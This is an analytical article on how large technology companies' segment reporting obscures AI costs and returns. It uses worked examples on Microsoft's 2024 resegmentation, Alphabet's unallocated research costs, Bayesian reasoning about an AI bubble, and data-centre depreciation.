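Microsoft's office segment, Productivity and Business Processes, became much larger in August 2024, when the company redrew its segment boundaries. The segment gained commercial Windows subscriptions and licences from More Personal Computing. The additions from Intelligent Cloud were a package of security and device-management tools and part of Power BI, a program for analysing business data.

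Because Microsoft later restated fiscal 2024 on the new basis, an analyst can compare both versions of the same year.

| Segment, fiscal 2024 | Revenue, old basis | Revenue, new basis | Operating income, old basis | Operating income, new basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | $77.7 billion | $106.8 billion | $40.5 billion | $59.7 billion |
| Intelligent Cloud | $105.4 billion | $87.5 billion | $49.6 billion | $37.8 billion |
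| More Personal Computing | $62.0 billion | $50.8 billion | $19.3 billion | $12.0 billion |

Microsoft's 2024 change to its segment boundaries moved $29.1 billion of revenue and $19.1 billion of operating income into the office software segment without any additional sales. Under the old boundaries, Intelligent Cloud was Microsoft's most profitable segment, with 45% of operating income. Under the new ones, it had 35% and office software had 55%. So office software earns most of Microsoft's profit only under the new boundaries.

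Microsoft had a reasonable case for the change, since it sells and manages these products together as Microsoft 365. The change also raised Azure's reported growth rate, because the products removed had been growing more slowly. Microsoft's forecast for Azure growth in the following quarter went from 28–29% under the old definition to about 33% under the new one. Rates published before August 2024 use the old definition, so comparing them with the new rate shows an acceleration that did not happen.

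### Alphabet keeps model research outside its segments

Both of Alphabet's large segments earn money from AI. Google Cloud rents out computing power and sells AI services to businesses. Google Services includes search, YouTube, Android and subscriptions such as Google One, which sells consumers access to more capable versions of Google's Gemini models. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Alphabet's chief executive attributed Cloud's 82% revenue growth to demand for AI infrastructure and services. He also described AI Overviews and AI Mode, which write answers to users' queries, as part of a single search experience. Advertising beside those answers counts as search revenue.

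Google Cloud also includes Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Google Docs. Microsoft reports its competing office software outside its cloud segment, Intelligent Cloud, so a comparison of the two segments includes office software only for Google.

Alphabet manages its data centres centrally and, according to its annual report for 2025, charges their cost, including depreciation, to segments, generally according to use, headcount or revenue. But it leaves some costs out of the segments and reports them as "Alphabet-level activities". These include the salaries and computing power for the shared AI research that develops its general AI models. Google Cloud's profit therefore excludes much of the cost of creating the model that answers a cloud customer's query, although the cost of answering the query can reduce that profit.

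Alphabet-level activities lost $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss was larger than Google Cloud's operating income of $13.9 billion. The category includes AI research as well as philanthropy, some finance and legal costs, and certain fines and settlements. Alphabet does not say how much each contributed.

The loss has continued to grow, reaching $7.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.5 billion a year earlier, according to 张's *豪赌AI烧穿现金牛，这次，市场不再“奖励烧钱”！* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The figure fits the other published results. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives total operating income of $40.6 billion, including $11.1 billion from Google Cloud. Subtracting Google Cloud's income and adding back both the $7.7 billion and a loss of about $2 billion at Other Bets, which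 covers ventures such as Waymo's driverless taxis, implies that Google Services earned about $39.2 billion.

Google Cloud's operating margin in that quarter was 36%. Three ways of treating the Alphabet-level loss show how much this depends on what Alphabet leaves out:

- If Cloud bears none of the loss, as in the published accounts, it earns $11.1 billion, a margin of 36%.
- If Cloud and Services share the loss in proportion to revenue, Cloud bears about $1.9 billion and its margin is 30%.
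- If Cloud bears the whole loss, it earns $3.4 billion, a margin of 11%.

The last case is too harsh on Google Cloud, since search uses the same models and some of the costs have nothing to do with AI. But a standalone business selling AI services would have to develop its own models or pay for someone else's. Google Cloud's published margin therefore shows fairly well what the segment adds to Alphabet's profit once the models exist, but it is a poor guide to the return on developing and selling AI.

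Alphabet's approach does have an advantage over Microsoft's. Alphabet keeps most of its model research costs in one place, so investors can see a total that includes them and watch that total grow. Microsoft spreads its equivalent costs across segment expenses, so outsiders can't add them up.

### How DeepMind's costs moved

Alphabet's present arrangement dates from 2023. Until then, it reported DeepMind, the London AI laboratory it bought in 2014, as one of its Other Bets. At the start of 2023, it moved DeepMind's costs to the corporate category. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* notes that the company then called this category "Corporate Costs, Unallocated". A few months later, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team whose costs it had included in Google Services, and put the costs of the combined group, Google DeepMind, in the same corporate category.

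In 2024, Alphabet moved more teams that build AI models from Google Services to Google DeepMind. It applied the change from the second quarter onwards and did not restate earlier periods, so Google Services' earlier results include costs that its later results leave out. This made the segment's profit growth look somewhat better than it was but did not affect Alphabet's total profit.

These moves made sense because the research serves search, the cloud and driverless cars, rather than any one of them. But they also removed a fast-growing cost from the segment whose profits are supposed to show that Alphabet can afford AI.

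### What Alphabet's expense figures show

The new rule on segment expenses has made the improvement in Google Cloud's profit margin easier to explain. In 2025, its revenue rose 36% but employee pay rose only 8%, so pay fell from 47% of revenue to 38%. Its other costs, which include the use of data centres, rose 37% and stayed at about 38–39% of revenue.

Google Cloud's margin therefore rose because revenue grew faster than payroll, not because data centre costs fell relative to sales. Alphabet can repeat this for some time, but not indefinitely, since pay is a shrinking share of costs. The trend at Microsoft is less favourable. Intelligent Cloud's gross margin has been falling as a share of revenue, and its profit rose almost as fast as sales only because operating expenses grew slowly. The two companies group their expenses differently, so an investor can compare the direction of these figures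 but not their size.

### Amazon has the clearest cloud segment

Amazon's North America and International segments contain its online and physical shops, advertising and Prime subscriptions. AWS sells computing power and access to AI models. Amazon's retail business also uses AWS data centres, and Amazon divides infrastructure costs among its segments according to use.

The division is fairly clean, but Amazon also puts AI into its shopping app and its Alexa voice assistant, which belong to the retail segments. Amazon assigns most technology costs other than computing infrastructure to its North America segment, so the salaries of engineers who build such features can reduce the profit of a segment that mainly sells consumer goods. The features may also increase sales there, which Amazon would record as retail or advertising revenue.

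Amazon discloses more about capital than Microsoft or Alphabet does. Its annual report lists each segment's assets, additions to property and equipment, and depreciation, so an analyst can compare AWS's profit with the capital AWS uses. This is impossible for Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud or Google Cloud. The comparison covers the whole cloud business, so it doesn't separate the return on AI chips from the return on ordinary storage.

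张 reports that AWS revenue rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 38.7%, which implies operating income of about $17.8 billion. Growth was faster than in the previous quarter, but the margin fell from 39.4%. AWS allocates research costs in its own way, so its margin is not directly comparable with Google Cloud's, just as Google Cloud's is not directly comparable with Microsoft's.

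A separate AI segment could reveal either a profit or a loss, as the first reports on cloud segments did. Amazon did not report AWS separately until 2015, and before then outsiders had to guess whether it made money. The first figures, published that April, showed quarterly revenue of about $1.6 billion and a healthy profit. When Alphabet first published Google Cloud's operating results, in early 2021, they showed a loss of $5.6 billion for 2020.

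### Meta has no cloud segment

Meta reports nearly all of its revenue in its Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Most of its AI chooses which posts and advertisements people see in these products, so Meta charges most of the cost to the same segment. Reality Labs also has some AI revenue from smart glasses with a built-in assistant.

Meta's results cannot be split into AI and non-AI businesses. Microsoft charges customers for Azure, but when Meta uses a data centre to improve its own advertising, it has no sale of computing power to record. If better recommendations persuade people to spend more time on Instagram, Meta earns more from advertisers, and the gain looks the same as growth in an ordinary advertising business.

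AI costs do appear in the results of Meta's Family of Apps segment, which had total costs of about $26 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If Meta's data centres fail to increase advertising revenue, rising depreciation will reduce the segment's margin. A falling margin would not prove that AI was a bad investment, since Meta might be spending ahead of revenue or facing legal costs. But Meta cannot separate its other profits from losses on AI, because both are in the same segment.

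### Oracle mixes the cloud with old licences

Oracle's cloud and licence segment brought in about 86% of the company's revenue in fiscal 2025. It includes the data centres that Oracle rents to AI companies. It also includes fees from customers who have used Oracle's database software for decades, and those fees cost relatively little to earn.

Combining software licences and rented AI data centres in one segment makes its margin hard to interpret. Suppose licences and support bring in $25 billion at a margin of 80%, and rented AI data centres bring in $10 billion at a margin of 15%. The segment earns $21.5 billion on $35 billion of revenue, a margin of 61%. If data-centre revenue doubles to $20 billion at the same margin, segment profit rises to $23 billion and the segment margin falls to 51%. An investor would see profit rising and the margin falling, but could not tell whether the new business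 was barely profitable or the old one was in decline.

Oracle reports cloud infrastructure revenue separately, which helps in measuring that business's growth but not its profit. Oracle's segment margins also exclude research and development, general administration and employees' share-based pay. Microsoft deducts such costs when calculating segment profit, so Oracle's segments look more profitable than they would under Microsoft's method.

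### Run rates and other voluntary figures

Companies sometimes fill these gaps with an AI "run rate", the revenue a business would earn in a year at its recent pace. They usually calculate it by multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four or the latest month's by twelve. A run rate is neither a forecast nor a full year's actual revenue.

"Run rate" does not always refer to AI revenue. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Pichai as saying that Alphabet was on "a half-trillion dollar revenue run rate". That figure is Alphabet's total quarterly revenue of $127.6 billion, including search and YouTube, multiplied by four.

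The choice of period matters a lot when a business is growing quickly. Google Cloud's revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 gives a run rate of $123 billion, about twice its 2025 revenue of $58.7 billion. Comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

Definitions of AI revenue vary even more. In January 2025 Microsoft reported a run rate of more than $13 billion for its AI business, counting sales of AI products and services. In October of that year, Zuckerberg said Meta's fully automated advertising tools had passed a run rate of $60 billion. That figure counts the advertising customers bought through the tools, and many of those customers would have bought advertisements without AI. The two figures therefore don't show which company had the larger AI business, even though Meta's is more than four times Microsoft's.

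Companies can also stop publishing a voluntary figure at any time. For several quarters, Microsoft told investors how much AI had contributed to Azure's growth. In the first three months of 2025, AI accounted for 16 of the 33 percentage points. Microsoft then dropped the figure, and investors lost the best available measure of AI's role in its cloud business. The figure was never part of the segment note, so no accounting rule required Microsoft to keep publishing it or explain why it stopped.

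Microsoft Cloud, another voluntary measure, is easy to confuse with the Intelligent Cloud segment. It combines Azure with commercial office subscriptions, most of LinkedIn and the online version of Dynamics. In fiscal 2026 it came to $214.4 billion, or 65% of Microsoft's revenue, while Intelligent Cloud accounted for 42%. Microsoft can therefore look heavily or moderately dependent on the cloud, depending on which figure a commentator uses.

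### Nvidia's split between buyers

Nvidia, a supplier to the hyperscalers, began in 2026 to report its data-centre sales to them separately from its sales to all other customers. The split helps show how much of Nvidia's business depends on a few large buyers, but it does not measure the hyperscalers' AI revenue.

One reason is that Nvidia records revenue when it delivers a chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Record quarterly sales at Nvidia may therefore have little immediate effect on Microsoft's segment profit, and no effect on its revenue until customers pay to use the chips.

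Nvidia's split is also based on who buys the chips, not who uses them. A hyperscaler may use a chip for its own advertising or rent it to an AI lab, and Nvidia's figure is the same in both cases. If a neocloud buys chips and rents them to Microsoft, Nvidia would count the sale outside the hyperscaler category, even though the demand came from a hyperscaler.

Finally, the figure leaves out chips that hyperscalers design for themselves, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units and Amazon's Trainium chips. If Google replaced some Nvidia chips with its own, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers could fall while Google's AI capacity grew. An analyst who used the split to compare companies would underestimate those that rely most on their own designs.

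### How much growth depends on the cloud

Segment figures show how much the companies depend on their cloud businesses, though they cannot isolate AI. Three of the five, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, have a cloud segment distinct enough to calculate this. Microsoft's figures are for the year to June 2026, Alphabet's compare the third quarter of 2026 with a year earlier, and Amazon's are for 2025.

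| Cloud segment | Share of company revenue | Share of operating income | Share of revenue growth | Share of operating income growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud | 42% | 37% | 63% | 46% |
| Google Cloud | 24% | 27% | 62% | 81% |
| AWS | 18% | 57% | 27% | 51% |

Cloud accounts for a larger share of growth than of revenue at all three companies, so they are becoming more dependent on it. At Microsoft, this shift was still accelerating at the end of the fiscal year. In the quarter to June 2026, Intelligent Cloud accounted for 69% of the company's revenue growth, and its revenue of $39.3 billion had overtaken the office segment's $37.8 billion.

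Alphabet's profits depend on the cloud even more than the table suggests. Alphabet (2026) recorded a $3.5 billion charge for a European competition fine in the third quarter of 2025, which made the following year's growth look stronger. Without that charge, Alphabet's operating income would have grown by about $5.8 billion, while Google Cloud's grew by $7.5 billion. The rest of the company, including Alphabet-level AI research, would therefore have earned less than it did a year earlier.

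These shares are not estimates of AI's contribution, because they include revenue from ordinary cloud services and leave out revenue from Copilot subscriptions and better-targeted advertising. They also include revenue from computing power that the companies sell to AI labs, whose ability to pay may depend on new investment.

Excluding their cloud segments, revenue at all three companies grew about 11% in these periods, compared with overall growth of 18% at Microsoft, 25% at Alphabet and 12% at Amazon. Excluding cloud changes Amazon's rate least because its retail business is so large. Operating income from Microsoft's other two segments rose 17%, but that figure includes both Copilot's revenue and a large share of the company's AI research costs.

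## What growth in search, shopping and office software does and does not prove

Growth in search, shopping and office software is evidence against an AI bubble only if that growth is more likely without a bubble than with one. People searched for plumbers, bought shampoo online and paid for Word before the AI boom, and most would keep doing so during a bubble. So the growth may be real but still be weak evidence about AI.

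### Putting numbers on the inference

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this growth should count. The rule is simplest with odds. The odds of "no bubble" are the probability that there is no bubble divided by the probability that there is one, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. Then:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence without a bubble ÷ probability of the evidence with a bubble)

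The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose an undecided investor thinks healthy non-AI growth is 90% likely without a bubble and 80% likely with one.

- Likelihood ratio: 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125
- New odds: 1 × 1.125 = 1.125
- New probability of no bubble: 1.125 ÷ (1 + 1.125) = 53%

The growth has moved the investor's estimate from 50% to 53%. Nobody has measured the likelihoods used here, and there have been too few bubbles to measure them well, but anyone can substitute other numbers and see how the result changes.

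| Growth if there is no bubble | Growth if there is a bubble | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no bubble, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.50 | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% |

The right row depends on the kind of bubble. If the worry is that data centres will not earn their cost of capital, 80% may be too low, because a boom in AI spending and share prices can lift advertising and shopping. Growth would then be slightly more likely with a bubble than without one. If the worry is that hyperscalers cannot pay their bills, 60% is more reasonable, since growing profits from their other businesses help to pay them. To get to 75%, someone would have to believe that established businesses rarely grow during a bubble.

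Counting several businesses doesn't help much either. Even if search, shopping and office software were independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.125, together they would raise the probability only to 59%. The true figure is lower because all three do well when the economy does.

Under the same assumptions, an absence of growth would be stronger evidence than growth. It has a 10% probability without a bubble and a 20% probability with one, so observing it would halve the odds that there is no bubble, reducing that probability to 33%. In the third quarter of 2026, the older businesses kept growing, but several of them slowed at the same time.

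### Amazon's slowdown and Prime Day

*Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's advertising revenue rose 10.9% to $19.64 billion, or 12% excluding currency effects, after growing 26% in the previous quarter. Revenue from online stores, which covers goods that Amazon itself sells, rose only 2%. That was the slowest growth in more than three years, according to IT之家's *豪掷 7500 亿美元押注 AI 遇挑战，美国科技巨头核心业务增速放缓* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

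Much of this comes from the timing of Prime Day. Amazon held the sale entirely in the third quarter of 2025, but moved it to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026. Amazon (2026) estimated that total third-quarter sales would otherwise have grown about four percentage points faster, which is about $7.2 billion on the previous year's $180.2 billion. If all of that belonged to the two retail segments, their combined growth would have been about 11% instead of 6%.

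For advertising, adding the second and third quarters together removes most of the distortion, because each year's pair contains one Prime Day:

- 2025: $15.69 billion + $17.70 billion = $33.39 billion
- 2026: $19.81 billion + $19.64 billion = $39.45 billion
- growth: 18%

Amazon's advertising had been growing at 22% without currency effects in each of the four quarters to March 2026. So growth probably slowed by about four percentage points rather than by half. Amazon's forecast of growth "in the high teens" for the fourth quarter fits that estimate. The timing of Prime Day doesn't explain everything, though. IT之家 reports that analysts had already allowed for it in their forecasts and that Amazon still missed them.

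### Why Google earned less from more searches

Google's search revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12%, and Google has no event like Prime Day that would explain the slowdown. Search revenue was $63.35 billion, almost unchanged from the $63.3 billion that PPC Land (2026) reported for the second quarter.

Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that growth slowed because the number of paid clicks grew more slowly, while the average price of a click kept rising at the same rate. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the price rose 4%, which together give the 12% growth (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12). Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11% and the price also rose 4%.

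Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the previous five years. Asked why revenue had not followed, chief business officer Philipp Schindler gave several reasons. One, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026), was that AI Mode earns less than traditional search. AI Mode had about a billion monthly users by then.

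The direct effect in that quarter may have been small. Bank of America analysts cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* calculated that reported growth fell by five points, but only by about three excluding currency movements. They attributed most of those three points to a year-earlier comparison that was two points harder than the second quarter's. That leaves roughly one point for everything else, including AI.

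One point a quarter could still add up. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown are temporary. Currency effects and comparisons with a strong prior year fade within a year or so. AI Mode's lower earnings will persist unless Google learns to sell advertising there, and people are moving to AI Mode.

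Whether this is bad for Google depends on what people would have done if AI Mode didn't exist. Suppose Google earns 10 cents from an ordinary search and 5 cents from an AI Mode search, and starts with 100 ordinary searches worth $10.

- **AI Mode adds searches.** People make 15 extra searches in AI Mode. Revenue rises to $10.75, even though the average search now earns 9.3 cents.
- **AI Mode replaces searches.** People make 15 of their original 100 searches in AI Mode. Revenue falls to $9.25, and the average search also earns about 9.3 cents.

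The average is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from a fall in revenue per search which is happening. Google (2025) had told investors a year earlier that AI Mode was already increasing the total number of searches, which supports the first case. But Ross Sandler, a Barclays analyst quoted by 张, noted that traditional searches were growing more slowly than searches overall. He expected the gap to widen as AI agents start searching on people's behalf.

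Google kept expanding advertising in AI Mode, adding ten more countries in the week of the results, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater told Bloomberg that new kinds of advertising usually start with low margins that later improve. He thought building agents that buy things for people and earn a commission would be a harder problem for Google.

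A search business can slow down because consumers like AI, which would not suggest that the technology is useless. The probability of slow growth in older products without a bubble is therefore higher than the 10% assumed earlier in the Bayesian test, so slow growth should change an investor's opinion less. Even so, Alphabet's shareholders may be paying for data centres to replace a very profitable product with a less profitable one. If Google would otherwise have lost search users to ChatGPT, the spending has prevented a larger loss, but segment reports cannot show the revenue Google would have lost without it.

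Office software faces a similar risk, even though Microsoft's segment grew about 16% in the year to June 2026. Microsoft charges for most office software by the user. If AI lets a company do the same work with fewer employees, Microsoft might sell fewer licenses for its other office software even as it sells more Copilot subscriptions.

### When AI raises "non-AI" revenue

AI can also make the older businesses grow faster. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that Meta's revenue rose 26% in the same quarter. Meta showed 10% more advertisements and their average price rose 14%, which its managers credited to better AI recommendations.

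Those figures don't isolate AI's contribution, because a strong economy or a rival's weakness also raises advertising prices. Morgan Stanley's analysts, according to 张, put the gap between Meta's advertising growth and Google's search growth at about 13 percentage points, and saw it as a sign that advertisers were moving money from Google to Meta. Any such shift leaves the two companies together with no more money to spend on AI.

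A company can measure the effect of AI better by giving a new system to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. The companies have published some effects of individual AI tools, though not all of them come from comparisons as clean as that:

- **Meta** reported in July 2025 that a new AI model for choosing advertisements had raised conversions by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. A conversion is a purchase or some other action that the advertiser wants.
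- **Google** told advertisers in 2025 that those who switched on AI Max, a set of AI tools for search campaigns, typically got 14% more conversions at a similar cost for each.
- **Amazon** said in October 2025 that shoppers who used Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, were 60% more likely to buy something. It expected Rufus to add more than $10 billion a year in sales.

Amazon's 60% is the weakest of these as evidence about cause and effect. Someone who asks a shopping assistant to compare two vacuum cleaners has probably already decided to buy one. The $10 billion is also a sales figure. At the North America segment's third-quarter operating margin of about 8%, it would produce roughly $800 million in operating profit, while Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026.

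Meta's figures are more impressive, but the return on its investment depends mostly on whether the improvements continue. As a rough calculation, a 5% gain on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion would be $10 billion a year. Meta planned to invest $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, so a single gain of that size would take many years to cover one year's spending. If Meta managed another 5% every year, the gains would compound to about $55 billion a year by the fifth year.

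Advertising growth is evidence that AI pays only if AI is causing it. In that case, it is good evidence that some AI pays, but advertising can't also be counted as a separate source of income that would be unaffected if AI disappointed. Part of the gain would survive, since Meta could keep using ranking systems that already work. But the success of those systems is weak evidence about the return on the much more expensive general models that companies are now building.

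AI companies' spending also raises revenue that looks unrelated to AI. An AI start-up that buys search advertisements and office subscriptions with investors' money adds to Google's and Microsoft's ordinary sales, and those sales disappear if the money runs out. Yahoo had this problem because many of its advertisers were other internet companies. When they failed, its revenue fell from $1.1 billion in 2000 to about $717 million in 2001.

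The direct effect of AI companies' spending is probably small today. Google search, Amazon advertising and Meta together took in about $22 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. To account for even a tenth of that, AI companies would have had to increase their advertising on those platforms by $2.2 billion in the quarter. Office subscriptions matter even less. If AI companies hired 100,000 people and bought each one a $60-a-month subscription, Microsoft would gain $72 million a year, while its office segment grew by $19.2 billion in fiscal 2026. The indirect effect is harder to estimate and could be larger. People whose shares have risen spend more, and retailers who expect that spending buy more advertising.

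### How investors reacted

Growth of 12% in search did not reassure investors. Alphabet's main shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst fall since the company went public in 2004. Lichtenberg reports that Bank of America then valued the core search business at about 10 times its earnings, compared with 18.7 times for the S&P 500 index of large American companies and 13 times for energy companies. A multiple that low usually means investors expect profits to stagnate or shrink.

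Newsroom America attributes the fall mainly to worry about the scale of the AI build-out, and the same results included a large rise in capital expenditure, so the fall should not be read as a judgment on search alone. Meta is a clearer case. Its advertising was growing more than twice as fast as Google's search business, yet Huxiu reports that its shares fell 7% after its results. Strong growth in the older business did not settle investors' doubts about what the new spending would earn.

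Bank of America's valuation also shows why search growth is a poor guide to whether Alphabet's shares are overpriced. The bank valued the whole company at about 19 times earnings and search at 10, with Google Cloud accounting for most of the difference. That split depends on the analysts' assumptions about the cloud business. If those assumptions are roughly right, any overpricing is more likely to be in the part of Alphabet that sells AI, and another good quarter for search would do little to rule it out.

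### The profitable companies of 2000

Jerome Powell left out some of the largest companies of the dot-com era when he contrasted today's profitable companies with dot-coms that were only "ideas." Microsoft, Intel and the network equipment maker Cisco were among the most valuable companies in the world in 2000, and all three were profitable and growing.

| Company | Revenue, fiscal 2000 | Net profit, fiscal 2000 | Fall in share price from its peak |
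|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $23.0 billion | $9.4 billion | about 65% by December 2000 |
| Intel | $33.7 billion | $10.5 billion | about 82% by October 2002 |
| Cisco | $18.9 billion | $2.7 billion | about 89% by October 2002 |

Someone who used the argument from profitable businesses in early 2000 would have judged the profits correctly but badly misjudged the shares. But the three companies reached that outcome in different ways, and each bears differently on the present.

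Microsoft's business hardly suffered, with revenue rising to $25.3 billion in fiscal 2001 and $28.4 billion in fiscal 2002. The problem was the share price, which at its peak valued the company at roughly $600 billion, or about 65 times its annual profit. If investors become willing to pay only 22 times profit, the shares lose two thirds of their value even if profit stays the same. A court ruling in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken competition law also contributed to the fall in Microsoft's shares, which did not return to their 1999 peak until 2016.

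Intel and Cisco had a different problem, because part of their profit came from the boom. Intel's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001 and its profit by almost 90%. Cisco had sold equipment to internet and telecom companies that paid with money from investors and lenders, including their own suppliers. When those customers stopped buying, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory and made a loss for the year. Its share price did not pass its March 2000 record until December 2025.

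Today's shares are much cheaper relative to profits than those of 2000. Cisco at its peak was worth about 200 times its annual profit, while Bank of America put Alphabet at about 19 times the profit it expected for 2027. The first figure uses past profit and the second a forecast, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain. This is decent evidence against a price bubble on the scale of 2000. Growth in search or shopping would not have provided this evidence, which comes from comparing price with profit. It also assumes that the forecast profits arrive, including those from AI.

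Given the history, it is hard to argue that growth is unlikely during a bubble. Windows and Office sold well in 2000, during one of the largest share-price bubbles on record.

### What diversified profits can do

The argument is strongest as a claim that a company's other businesses would keep it out of financial distress, as Andy Wu said of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It is weaker as a claim that there is no bubble. A company with such businesses can finish a half-built data centre or leave it empty, whereas an indebted one might have to sell it for whatever it can get. A forced sale would also lower the value of everyone else's data centres.

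The dot-com crash supports this. Microsoft, Intel and Cisco survived, while telecom companies that had borrowed heavily to lay cable went bankrupt. More recently, Meta's shares fell in 2022 to about a quarter of their peak value, partly because it was spending heavily on virtual reality and partly because advertising had weakened. Advertising still brought Meta a net profit of $23 billion that year, and the company cut jobs and budgets and recovered.

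These profits give less protection if they shrink when AI fails. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from its older businesses and then loses $60 billion on AI. It still makes $40 billion if the older businesses hold steady, but only $10 billion if the end of the boom causes a recession that cuts their profits by 30%. Advertising is especially exposed to a recession because companies can cut it quickly when sales weaken. A business that AI has begun to replace, as may be happening to search, also gives less dependable protection than its past profits suggest.

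The protection does not extend to the labs and neoclouds that worried Wu, unless a hyperscaler chooses to put in more money. A hyperscaler might even protect itself at other companies' expense. It can save cash most quickly in a downturn by no longer ordering chips and buildings, which would reduce the income of Nvidia, the construction companies and their lenders.

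## Whether profits from other businesses can pay for the AI build-out

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's operating income rose 21% to $155.2 billion, while its free cash flow fell from $71.6 billion to $67.0 billion. They moved in opposite directions because Microsoft deducts the cost of new data centres from free cash flow immediately but from operating income over many years.

Segment profit has the same limitation because it is a share of operating income. It also includes sales that customers have not yet paid for, and it deducts share-based pay, which cost Microsoft $12.4 billion in fiscal 2026 but used no cash. A segment's profit can therefore differ greatly from the cash the segment makes available for AI.

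### What happens to the cost of a data centre

Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a data centre, $3 billion for the building and $7 billion for servers and network equipment. It first records the whole sum as an asset, so profit does not change. Once the site opens, the company spreads the cost over the years it expects to use each part:

- building: $3 billion ÷ 15 years = $0.2 billion a year
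- servers and network equipment: $7 billion ÷ 5 years = $1.4 billion a year
- total depreciation: $1.6 billion a year

Customers pay $2.8 billion a year to use the site, and power, staff and repairs cost $0.8 billion. After $1.6 billion of depreciation, the annual operating profit is $0.4 billion. In cash, the company is down $8 billion after the first year and then takes in a net $2 billion a year until it has to replace the servers.

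The company must also charge the depreciation to its segments. If cloud customers account for half the use, search for a quarter and model research for a quarter, allocating the depreciation by use puts $0.8 billion in the cloud segment and $0.4 billion in search. The company might keep the research share outside the segments, as Alphabet does, or spread it across all of them, as Microsoft does.

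Suppose the company builds one such site in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. Its older businesses bring in $20 billion a year, in both profit and cash, and the company pays no tax.

| Year | Data centres open | Company operating profit | Spending on new sites | Company free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $20.4 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion |
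| 2 | 3 | $21.2 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 | 6 | $22.4 billion | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| 4 | 10 | $24.0 billion | $40 billion | $0 |

Profit has grown by 18% and every site is profitable, yet the company has no spare cash left. If it stopped building in year 5, free cash flow would rise to $40 billion. Weak free cash flow therefore doesn't prove that an investment is bad, and a company may be unable to afford its investments even while its profit is rising.

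Microsoft has not yet deducted most of the cost of its recent building from its profits. It spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in fiscal 2026 but recorded only $34.3 billion of depreciation, up from $22.0 billion a year earlier. If spending stayed level, depreciation would keep rising towards the amount spent for years. The gap between the two, about $82 billion, is more than half of Microsoft's operating income, and revenue from the new sites will have to grow enough to cover it.

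### How long a server lasts

Depreciation depends on how long a company expects its equipment to be useful. Microsoft assumes two to six years for servers and network equipment. In the example above, a six-year life would raise the site's annual profit from $0.4 billion to about $0.6 billion, while a three-year life would turn it into a loss of about $0.5 billion. The cash flows would be the same until the servers need replacing.

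Companies disagree about how long servers will last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, because AI was making technology change faster. According to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, this added $1.4 billion to depreciation that year, mainly at AWS. In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

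Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accuses the big technology companies of deliberately overstating the useful lives of their equipment. Huxiu reports that he estimates this will inflate their profits by a total of about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or roughly $59 billion a year across several companies. Subtracting that amount would not eliminate their overall profits, but it could eliminate much of their profit from AI, which uses the disputed equipment.

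A rough calculation for Microsoft shows how much the assumed lifespan of equipment affects profit. During fiscal 2026, the company held an average of $174 billion of servers, network equipment and software, at original cost. Depreciating that over six years comes to $29 billion a year, compared with $44 billion a year over four years. The difference is about 9% of operating income. The calculation is imprecise because the total includes software and equipment that was not yet running.

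Wang and Chen give reasons to expect chips to have short useful lives. Old chips may not suit new kinds of model, and more efficient hardware may take over the work of running models. Chips could stay useful for longer, though, because companies can move old ones to less demanding work and customers want every chip they can get. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud growth*). But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about what a chip bought that year will earn in 2031, when the companies may have built several times as much capacity.

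### Amazon's segments and who paid for AWS

Only Amazon publishes enough data to estimate whether its older businesses paid for its data centres. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not report segment assets, and Alphabet includes depreciation in each segment's "other costs" without listing it separately.

Each segment's operating income in Amazon's *Segment Information*, plus depreciation and minus additions to property, roughly measures the cash that business produced or needed.

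| Year | AWS | North America and International |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 2024 | –$0.1 billion | $16.5 billion |
| 2025 | –$29.4 billion | $11.2 billion |

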